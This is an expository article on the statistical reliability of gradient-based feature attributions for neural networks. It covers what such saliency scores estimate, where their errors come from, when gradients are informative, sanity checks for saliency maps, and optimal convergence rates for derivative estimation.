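# Statistical reliability of gradient-based feature attributions for neural networks

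## What is a gradient attribution, and what could it be an estimate of?

A gradient attribution scores each input feature of a neural network for one particular prediction, using the slope of the network's output with respect to that feature. A feature gets a large score if increasing it slightly would raise the output steeply, and a score close to zero if the output would hardly change. For images, people usually draw the scores as a second picture, called a saliency map, in which bright pixels have steep slopes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists feature attribution among the main ways people try to make sense of complex predictive models.

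*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) distinguishes two uses of the scores, which are debugging, where an engineer wants to know why a network got an image wrong, and the discovery of phenomena, where a scientist hopes to learn about the world from a network that predicts it well. One of its examples of discovery is a study that used saliency maps to find the region of retinal photographs related to anaemia. An engineer debugging the same network might run the same code and get the same numbers, but would use them to learn about the network rather than about eyes.

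In statistics, the estimand of a computed number is the quantity it is meant to estimate. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that attributions need the same discipline as any other statistic. They describe an attribution as a rule that takes a complicated function and returns a short list of numbers, and the derivative is one such rule. They complain that research papers on explanation seldom address what the numbers mean, which is a separate question from how to compute them.

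### From a trained network to a vector of slopes

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each with $d$ input features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and an outcome $Y$. The regression function $f_0(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the true average outcome among all cases with inputs $x$. If $Y$ is 1 for patients with a disease and 0 for patients without it, $f_0(x)$ is the probability of disease given the measurements $x$. We cannot observe $f_0$ directly. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the $n$ examples, which produces a function $\hat f$ ("f-hat") that approximates $f_0$ with varying accuracy.

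A standard network of $L$ layers alternates two operations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write it as

$$\hat f(x) = W^L \phi\big(W^{L-1}\phi(\cdots\phi(W^1 x + b^1)\cdots) + b^{L-1}\big) + b^L,$$

where the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ hold the trained weights and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice of $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side. A network with only ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear: it consists of flat facets, with a constant slope on each facet and a sudden change of slope at every edge.

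The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives $\partial \hat f / \partial x_j$ at one input $x$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also drives training, computes it with the chain rule. A forward pass records the slope of $\phi$ at every unit. A backward pass then multiplies the weights and the recorded slopes together, layer by layer:

$$\nabla \hat f(x)^\top = W^L D^{L-1} W^{L-1} \cdots D^1 W^1,$$

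with the slopes of layer $l$ on the diagonal of $D^l$. Apart from rounding there is no approximation in this. At the edge between two facets the slope does not exist, and software picks a value by convention.

### The four methods

The plain gradient uses the input gradient itself as the attribution:

$$A_j(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

People who use linear models often treat a large coefficient as a sign of an important feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) sought to extend this habit to deep networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A network is roughly linear near a given image, so its slopes there can serve as the coefficients. To make their maps, they took the absolute value of each slope and, for colour images, the largest value across the colour channels. They differentiated the raw score of a class, not its probability, so their slopes have to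 be put on the same scale as the slope of $f_0$ before the two are compared.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature:

$$A_j(x) = x_j \frac{\partial \hat f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proposed gradient times input to improve saliency maps, and read the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the feature to zero would change the output. Multiplying by the input also changes what the attribution measures. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two investments that grow to a total capital of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound adds far more to the total in the second investment. But an investor who has put 1,000 pounds into the first and 50 into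 the second gets 1,050 pounds from the first and 500 from the second, so gradient times input ranks the first higher.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $K$ noisy copies of the input:

$$A_j(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) averaged gradients over noisy copies of the input to clean up speckled saliency maps. They suspected that the speckle came from gradients that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. The user sets the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies. In the paper's trials, the maps changed little beyond 50 copies.

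Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the input $x$:

$$A_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses the problem that a gradient can give a score of zero to a feature that clearly mattered. Its example is the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, gives the feature a score of 1. In general, its scores add up to $\hat f(x) - \hat f(x')$, a property called completeness.

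All four formulas contain $\hat f$ but not $f_0$. They also define importance differently, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no rigorous definition in this field. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Four possible estimands

An engineer debugging a network wants the slope of that particular network, $\partial \hat f/\partial x_j$ at $x$. The plain gradient is the estimand itself, so it has no sampling error, and a second network trained on other data would be irrelevant.

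The scientist wants the slope of the regression function, $\partial f_0/\partial x_j$ at $x$. An early paper, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), first defined an explanation as the slope of the true class probability, then gave a second definition using the learned model's probability instead, because the true distribution is unknown. Statisticians call the gradient of a fitted function a plug-in gradient when it is used to estimate the gradient of $f_0$.

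A gradient attribution can go wrong even in simple cases. Baehrens and colleagues show a support vector machine classifier trained on one feature, with one cluster of points per class. Far outside the clusters, its decision function falls back towards zero, so at the extreme left and right its slope points to the wrong class, even though the classifier may still label points there correctly.

Even the exact slope of $f_0$ measures association, not a causal effect. Rain is more likely when a barometer's reading is lower, so $f_0$ changes with the reading, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. Sarpong and Commey make this point about gradient methods in general. They add that a causal interpretation requires assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state these assumptions.

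A scientist with a more modest goal may want only a result that does not depend on one training run. The estimand is then the average slope over the networks that the same training procedure could have produced, $E[\partial \hat f/\partial x_j]$. Ye and Farnia define their reference map as this average, taken over all training sets of size $n$ from the same source and over the randomness of training. A narrower version keeps the data fixed and averages only over training noise, which comes from random initial weights and the order of the training batches. Both averages describe the training procedure, so they include any mistake that every network it produces makes.

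Last, someone may want to know only whether an input is relevant at all, that is, whether $f_0$ ever depends on $x_j$ when the other inputs stay fixed. This is a yes-or-no property of $f_0$ as a whole, and a slope at one point cannot settle it: $f_0(x) = x^2$ has slope zero at $x = 0$ although $x$ is the only thing that matters. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019) treats the network as an estimator of an unknown regression function and builds its test for an input on a weighted average of squared slopes,

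$$\int \left(\frac{\partial \hat f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 d\mu(x),$$

where the analyst chooses the weights $\mu$. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. With $f_0$ in place of $\hat f$, and for a smooth $f_0$, the integral is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant over the region that $\mu$ covers.

### Where the errors come from

Write $\hat g$ for the network's slope in one feature at one input, and $g_0$ for the slope of $f_0$ there. Over repeated draws of the training data and repeated training runs, the average squared error splits in two:

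$$E\big[(\hat g - g_0)^2\big] = \big(E[\hat g] - g_0\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat g).$$

The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is the error that remains after averaging over all those repetitions. The second is the variance, the scatter of single results around their average. $E[\hat g]$ is the average slope over possible networks, so a researcher who retrains many times on fresh data and averages the results will get closer to it, which reduces the variance but not the bias. The variance comes partly from the finite sample of data and partly from training noise, and averaging over retrainings on the same data reduces only the part from training noise.

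A method adds Monte Carlo error to the other errors whenever it replaces an exact average with an average over random draws, as SmoothGrad does with its noisy copies. More draws reduce this error but take more computing time. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the error of partial dependence and accumulated local effects plots, which show how predictions change with a feature on average, into model bias, estimation bias, model variance and Monte Carlo variance. Its theorems do not cover the slope at a single input, but the error in that slope can be divided in the same way.

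| Estimand | Finite data | Training noise | Monte Carlo sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of this network | No error | No error | Only if the method samples |
| Slope of the regression function | Bias and variance | Bias and variance | Only if the method samples |
| Average slope over possible networks | Variance, unless the average holds the data fixed | Variance | Only if the method samples |
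| Relevance of an input | Wrong verdicts in either direction | Wrong verdicts in either direction | If random inputs stand in for the integral |

More data does not necessarily solve these problems. An estimate is consistent if it approaches its estimand as the sample size $n$ grows, but consistent predictions do not guarantee consistent slopes. An assumption about smoothness links the two. The smoothness order $s$ of a function is roughly the number of bounded derivatives it is assumed to have. It also governs the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which the worst-case error can shrink as $n$ grows.

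### A small wiggle

Take a single input, a true relation $f_0(x) = x$, and a fitted function

$$\hat f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(x/0.0001).$$

The predictions are never off by more than 0.01. The slope of $f_0$ is 1 everywhere. The slope of $\hat f$ is

$$\hat f'(x) = 1 + 100\cos(x/0.0001),$$

which swings between −99 and 101. At $x = 0$ it is 101, and a step of about 0.0003 to the right takes it to −99. On almost half of the line it has the wrong sign. Backpropagation would return every one of these values correctly, because they are the slopes of $\hat f$.

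A test of predictive accuracy would probably not detect the wiggle, which adds 0.00005 to the mean squared error. If the outcomes have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise alone contributes 0.01. On 10,000 test cases, chance then shifts the measured error by about 0.00014, nearly three times what the wiggle adds.

Retraining exposes the problem only if the wiggle differs between networks. If each new network has the same wiggle shifted sideways by a random amount, the average slope over networks is exactly 1. The whole error is then variance, which anyone who trains a handful of networks will notice. But if the architecture forces all networks to wiggle in step, the variance is zero and the maps agree perfectly, even though they all give a slope of 101 at $x = 0$ instead of 1.

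SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.001 spreads its noisy copies of the input over many periods of the wiggle, so the exact average gradient over the noise is 1 to many decimal places. With 50 copies, however, the Monte Carlo error has a standard deviation of about 10, so a score of −9 would not be unusual.

The wiggle can also be in an irrelevant input. Let $f_0(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and $\hat f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(x_2/0.0001)$. The average squared slope of $\hat f$ is 1 in $x_1$ and about 5,000 in $x_2$, even though $f_0$ does not depend on $x_2$.

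The error in the gradient can grow even as the predictions improve. The functions $\hat f_n(x) = x + \sin(n^2 x)/n$ include the example above as the case $n = 100$. As $n$ grows, the largest error in the predictions shrinks like $1/n$ while the largest error in the slope grows like $n$, so the predictions are consistent but the plug-in gradient is not. A smoothness assumption would exclude this sequence, because the second derivative reaches one million at $n = 100$ and grows without bound as $n$ increases.

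The sine is a made-up example, and a trained network need not behave this badly, but milder versions do occur. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the slopes for one pixel while moving an image along a segment so short that its two ends look identical to a person. The slopes changed markedly, even though the network classified every image along the segment correctly. This is evidence of fluctuation in $\hat f$, but the plot can't show how far those slopes were from the slope of $f_0$, because $f_0$ is unknown for photographs.

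## What does an exactly computed gradient reveal about the network?

The gradient computed by backpropagation is an exact measure of how fast a network's output starts to change as a feature moves away from its current value. Most people who look at an attribution want to know something broader, such as whether the feature matters after a change of realistic size, or how the network responds to similar inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes eight attribution methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, as local approximations of the network that differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure approximation error. The plain gradient's neighbourhood is infinitely small, so how much it reveals about the rest of the network depends on what else the reader knows.

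### Ruling out functions

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build a definition on this dependence. (A later version of the paper has the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) They start from a reader who knows only that the network $\hat f$ belongs to some set $\mathcal F$ of functions, such as all linear functions. The reader first learns the prediction at an input $x_0$, which leaves the functions

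$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal F : g(x_0) = \hat f(x_0)\}.$$

The gradient then narrows these down to

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : \nabla g(x_0) = \nabla \hat f(x_0)\}.$$

Günther and colleagues require the second set to be less flexible, not just smaller, and they measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity. The output of a decision tree, for example, is constant on boxes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the slope is zero at $x_0$ does make the set smaller, but it rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at $x_0$, so the reader still knows almost nothing about the tree.

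Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and toss a coin for each one to get a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average that best agreement over all draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal F) = E\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right].$$

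A set with only one function has complexity zero, because the coin tosses cancel out on average. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, the highest possible complexity is 1, and a set reaches it if it can match every pattern of labels. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$. By this standard, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is uninformative, even though it is perfectly faithful to the network.

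Whether the gradient is informative depends on the set the reader starts from:

| What the reader knows about the function | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| It is linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| It is differentiable and stays within a small distance of a linear function | No |
| It is differentiable | No |
| It is a polynomial of any degree | No |
| It is a polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients | Yes |
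| Its slopes are bounded | No |
| Its slopes are bounded and change slowly | Yes |
| It is linear on each of several known regions | Yes |

In a simple case, the reader knows that $\hat f$ is linear in a single feature and that $\hat f(2) = 5$. Infinitely many lines pass through that point. Once the reader learns that the slope is 3, only $\hat f(x) = 3x - 1$ remains, and the complexity of the set of possible functions falls to zero.

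### Altering a function in a tiny neighbourhood

If the reader knows only that a function stays close to a straight line, its slope at $x_0$ may reflect nothing but a wiggle like the sine wave in the previous section. To prove that the gradient is uninformative here, Günther and colleagues show that a reader who knows it can fit random labels just as well as one who does not:

1. Draw the $n$ random inputs. With probability 1 none of them is exactly $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them.
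2. Take any function $g$ in the set that has the right prediction at $x_0$ but possibly the wrong gradient.
3. Replace $g$ with $\hat f$ inside a ball of half the radius, keep $g$ outside the full ball, and join the two smoothly in between.
4. The new function has the right gradient at $x_0$. It also agrees with $g$ at all $n$ inputs, so it fits the labels equally well.

This works for every $g$ and every pattern of labels, so the complexity does not depend on $n$. The proof also applies to the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. A polynomial can't be changed only inside one small ball, but if the degree is unlimited, some polynomial passes through all the labelled points and has the required slope at $x_0$.

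Günther and colleagues conclude that gradients and similar explanations give no tangible information about deep networks, but their proofs don't go that far. The proofs assume that the reader knows only that the function is differentiable. A network with a fixed number of units lacks the freedom that step 3 requires, because every extra bend takes extra units or changes the function elsewhere. ReLU networks are also not differentiable at the edges between their facets. The paper's closest result to this case is in the last row of the table. If the reader knows where the facets lie, the gradient and the prediction together determine the function on the whole facet around $x_0$. People who receive an explanation rarely know where the facets lie, although an engineer with the weights can work it out.

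### Slopes that change slowly

Limiting how steep the function can be does not make the gradient informative, because step 3 can still produce a small, sudden change of direction. The reader also needs a limit on curvature. Suppose that the gradient at two inputs never differs by more than $\beta$ times the distance between them. Then every function $g$ in the set satisfies

$$\big|g(x_0 + h) - g(x_0) - \nabla g(x_0)^\top h\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\|h\|^2.$$

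If the slope in some direction is $v > 0$, the function therefore stays above $g(x_0)$ for every step shorter than $2v/\beta$ in that direction. If all the random inputs land in this region and all their labels are −1, a function that slopes the other way fits them better than any function with the known gradient. Such draws have positive probability, so knowing the gradient strictly lowers the complexity.

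An informative gradient may reveal only a little about the network. With a slope of 1 and $\beta = 10$, the reader knows the direction of change for steps of up to 0.2. The sine wave is much steeper at $x = 0$ but can also bend far more sharply, so the guarantee covers steps of only about 0.0002. The gradient counts as informative in both cases. Günther and colleagues leave open how large $\beta$ can be before an explanation stops being useful in practice, but they point out that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

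A developer can also supply the missing knowledge with the explanation. Günther and colleagues propose reporting the gradient with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$, and certifying that the gradients at any two inputs within distance $r$ of $x_0$ differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between those inputs. The combined explanation is informative even if the reader otherwise knows only that the slopes are bounded. Checking the gradient at a sample of nearby inputs cannot certify this, because the gradient could change sharply between them. For a ReLU network, an engineer with the weights can exactly compute the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest edge of its facet. This distance is a valid radius because the gradient is constant within it, but it may be very short.

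Günther and colleagues argue that without a guarantee of simplicity or stability, these explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation, including under the European Union's AI Act. Providers can also deliberately alter explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many queries an outside auditor would need to check them for consistency.

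### How quickly slopes change in deep networks

The size of $\beta$ in real networks has to be measured. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined how slopes vary between inputs in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest networks had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart.

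With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, with no visible relation between neighbouring grid points. A 50-layer residual network, whose skip connections carry each layer's input past it to the next layer, fell between the two.

The cause is the way ReLU units switch on and off. The slope of the output is a sum over all the paths through the network that use only active units. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for each of two inputs, and a quarter are active for both. Half of the units that are active for the first input are then inactive for the second. Each layer therefore halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common, and the correlation between their slopes after $L$ layers is

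$$\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

For ten layers this is about 0.001. In residual networks without normalisation the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 for ten layers. If a residual network uses batch normalisation, which puts the signals in each layer on a common scale, and multiplies each layer's contribution by a constant, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. With a constant of 0.1, the predicted correlation in a 100-layer network is still 0.7.

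The formula does not apply to inputs that are arbitrarily close together, because two inputs on the same facet have the same active units and therefore the same slope. The grid experiment suggests that in a random 24-layer network, the slopes at two inputs 0.016 apart are already unrelated.

Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering, so their results do not estimate curvature in a trained network. Skip connections and normalisation have also become standard since 2017, which makes the slower rates more relevant than $1/2^L$. Some fluctuation remains after training, since Smilkov and colleagues used a trained classifier when they tracked the slopes between two indistinguishable images. To know how far to trust a particular gradient, an engineer has to measure that network's slopes around that input.

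### A narrower question

A gradient that is uninformative in the sense of Günther and colleagues can still be useful to an engineer who only wants to know whether a tiny increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. The sign of a non-zero slope gives the answer for any differentiable function, however irregular the function is elsewhere. Rademacher complexity does not reflect this answer because it depends on how well functions fit random inputs, which almost never land close enough to $x_0$ for the answer to apply.

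Even the network's own outputs can be uninformative by this standard. The set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 has complexity 1 before the reader has seen anything. Its complexity is still 1 after the reader has seen the network's exact output at a million inputs, because for any labels at the new random inputs, some differentiable function fits both those labels and the outputs already seen. The negative result therefore comes less from gradients than from how little the reader assumes.

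Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They reply that nobody can formally judge an explanation method by considering each explanation in isolation, and that the methods probe the function at other inputs anyway. These are good reasons to study how explanations behave across inputs, but an explanation of a single decision still has value.

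*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) includes a positive result about small changes to one feature. A user moves the feature by at most $\delta$ and wants to distinguish networks whose output changes by no more than $\delta\varepsilon/2$ from networks whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. According to the proposition, a test based on the gradient never makes a mistake if $\delta$ is small enough. The wording implies that one $\delta$ works for a whole set of functions, but no single $\delta$ works for all differentiable functions, since a function can be flat at $x$ and climb steeply within distance $\delta$ of it. The claim does hold for functions with limited curvature. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, $\delta = \varepsilon/(2\beta)$ is small enough, and the user can classify the network by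 whether the size of the slope exceeds $3\varepsilon/4$.

### Why complete attributions can hide the local slope

The impossibility theorems in the same paper cover methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but not the plain gradient. SHAP scores features by how much fixing their values changes the average output. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output over the baselines if there are several. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

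For a network with a single feature, an input of $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the feature's score to equal $\hat f(1) - \hat f(0)$. The function $\hat f(x) = x$ therefore gets a score of 1. A second function climbs from 0 to 1.2 between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.8$, then falls with a slope of −1. It also equals 1 at $x = 1$, so it gets the same score, although increasing the feature now lowers the output. The gradient at $x = 1$ distinguishes the two functions, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

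Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example. In their setting, a user relies on the attribution alone to decide which of two behaviours, such as rising or falling, the output shows within some distance of $x$. For any two behaviours and any score, they construct two networks that each show one of the behaviours near $x$ but bend elsewhere so that both receive that score. The user's worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour therefore add up to at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The theorem requires a baseline that lies partly outside this neighbourhood and a set of networks flexible enough to bend in this way, such as ReLU networks of moderate size.

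This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might not contain such misleading bends. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived functions. The first is a calculation for the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under a condition on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

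The other is an experiment on eight datasets of tables and images. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near $x$, could do better.

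On images, every method was close to guessing, including the exact gradient. Slopes that change within the 10% range would explain this, but there are other possibilities. Each feature was a single pixel, which may barely affect the output, and for smaller ranges the researchers ran into rounding problems because the output did not change at all. They recommend evaluating the network directly at many altered inputs once the question is clear, which is also how they found the correct answers in the experiment.

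A newer preprint with a similar name, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns a different problem, the ranking of correlated features.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

An attribution cannot help with debugging if it would look the same for an untrained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten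 digits and pictures of clothing.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input appear sensitive to a network's weights depends on how one compares the maps. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a bird in one of the photographs was still recognisable in the maps, and the rankings of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. Gradient times input gives a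 pixel with value zero a score of zero in any network, so a digit on a black background leaves its outline on the map whatever the weights are. Integrated Gradients has the same property with a black baseline.

Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can show edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant within a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up on the map even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced images that closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

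An exact derivative was almost certain to pass the first test, because new weights give a new function with new slopes. Passing does not show that its maps help anyone find a bug. A failure can also have more than one cause. When layers are randomised from the output down, the lower layers keep their trained weights until they are reached, and some of the structure left on the map may come from features they still detect. This cannot explain maps that persist after every layer has been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture, and that measuring how similar two images look to a person is an unsolved problem.

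The networks in these tests are small and old by current standards, but the argument about multiplying by the input is algebraic and applies to networks of any size. Anyone who sees an object's outline on such a map can repeat the first test by recomputing the map with random weights.

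## Why is a slope harder to estimate than a value?

The data contain noisy outcomes but no direct measurements of the slope of the regression function $f_0$. Estimating a slope therefore means comparing outcomes at inputs some distance apart and dividing the difference by that distance. Estimating the value $f_0(x)$ doesn't require this division, which amplifies the noise when the distance is short. A longer distance reduces the amplification, but $f_0$ can bend in between, so the result may differ from the slope at $x$.

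### Two noisy measurements

Take a single input and outcomes $Y(x)$ that equal $f_0(x)$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The simplest estimate of the slope is the difference quotient over a step $h$:

$$\frac{Y(x+h) - Y(x)}{h}.$$

Its variance is $2\sigma^2/h^2$, because the noise from both outcomes gets divided by the step. It also has a bias, because it measures the average slope between $x$ and $x+h$ instead of the slope at $x$. If the second derivative of $f_0$ is never larger than $B$ in size, the bias is at most $Bh/2$. The mean squared error is therefore at most

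$$\frac{B^2h^2}{4} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{h^2},$$

which is smallest at $h = (8\sigma^2/B^2)^{1/4}$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the best step is about 0.53:

| Step | Largest bias | Standard deviation | Worst-case root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

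A single outcome is an unbiased estimate of the value $f_0(x)$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Backpropagation can shrink the step to zero because $\hat f$ is a known formula without noise, but this is impossible with the noisy outcomes themselves.

### Averaging over a window

More observations do not help if the analyst only compares neighbours, because the neighbours also get closer together. With $n$ evenly spaced inputs, the variance of these difference quotients grows like $n^2$. *Derivative Estimation with Local Polynomial Fitting* (De Brabanter, De Brabanter and colleagues, 2013) simulates 300 observations of a wavy curve, with inputs between 0.25 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. The quotients between neighbours have a standard deviation of about 56, while the true slope never exceeds about 32.

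The problem is even worse when the inputs are random. Among 300 random points on an interval of length 1, the closest two are typically about 1/90,000 apart, so their difference quotient has a standard deviation of more than 12,000.

De Brabanter and colleagues reduce the noise by combining $k$ quotients around each point $x_i$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\frac{Y_{i+j} - Y_{i-j}}{x_{i+j} - x_{i-j}}, \qquad w_j = \frac{6j^2}{k(k+1)(2k+1)}.$$

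The weights favour distant pairs, whose quotients are less noisy. With $k = 12$, the standard deviation in the simulated example drops from 56 to about 1.1, but the estimates become biased near the peaks and troughs of the true slope. In general, the bias is of order $k/n$ and the variance of order $n^2/k^3$. The best $k$ grows like $n^{4/5}$, and the root mean squared error then shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$. Liu and De Brabanter (2020) obtain the same rate for randomly placed inputs in *Smoothed Nonparametric Derivative Estimation using Weighted Difference Quotients*.

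A similar calculation works for $d$ inputs. A window of width $h$ around $x$ contains about $nh^d$ observations, so averaging over the window leaves noise of order $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. If $f_0$ has smoothness order $s$, a suitable polynomial fitted inside the window has a bias of order $h^s$ in the value. For the slope, both terms get divided by $h$:

$$\text{value error} \approx h^s + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nh^d}}, \qquad \text{slope error} \approx h^{s-1} + \frac{1}{h\sqrt{nh^d}}.$$

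In both cases the two terms balance when $h$ is of order $n^{-1/(2s+d)}$.

### Stone's rates

No estimator can improve on the resulting rates in the worst case. The statistician Charles Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, proved that the best possible errors at a point are of order

$$n^{-s/(2s+d)} \ \text{for values} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n^{-(s-1)/(2s+d)} \ \text{for slopes}.$$

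Stone first proves that for every estimator, the class of functions with smoothness $s$ contains some on which the error is at least of this order with a probability that does not vanish as $n$ grows. He then proves that one estimator achieves this rate for the whole class. It fits a polynomial by least squares to the observations in a window of width $n^{-1/(2s+d)}$ and takes the polynomial's value or slope at the centre as the estimate.

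The theorem also covers outcomes that are either 0 or 1, such as the presence of a disease. *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) extended the result from a single point to a whole region. The exponents are the same for the average error over the region. For the largest error, $\log n / n$ replaces $1/n$.

### A bump too small to detect

The first half of the proof constructs two functions that are almost impossible to tell apart from $n$ observations but have different slopes. One is some smooth function $f_0$. The other is $f_0 + g$, where $g$ is a bump of width $h$ and height $h^s$ around the point of interest $x_0$:

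$$g(x) = h^s\,\psi\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{h}\right).$$

Here $\psi$ is a fixed, smooth, lopsided bump with a non-zero value and a non-zero slope at its centre. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Each derivative of $g$ brings in a factor of $1/h$, so the derivative of order $s$ has size $h^s/h^s = 1$ for every $h$. Adding the bump therefore keeps the function in the class, up to a constant factor in the height.
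2. About $nh^d$ observations fall on the bump, and it shifts each of their averages by about $h^s$.
3. The evidence for the bump is the sum of the squared shifts divided by the noise variance, which is of order $nh^d \cdot h^{2s}/\sigma^2 = nh^{2s+d}/\sigma^2$.
4. If $h = n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, this no longer depends on $n$. The bump shrinks as the data grow, just fast enough to remain equally hard to detect.
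5. At $x_0$ the two functions differ by about $h^s$ in value and $h^{s-1}$ in slope. An estimator with a reliably smaller error than half of either gap would reveal which function is the true one, which step 4 rules out.

If the noise is Gaussian, the evidence in step 3 equals 1 and the two functions are equally likely, even someone who knows the bump's exact shape and position will pick the wrong function at least 31% of the time.

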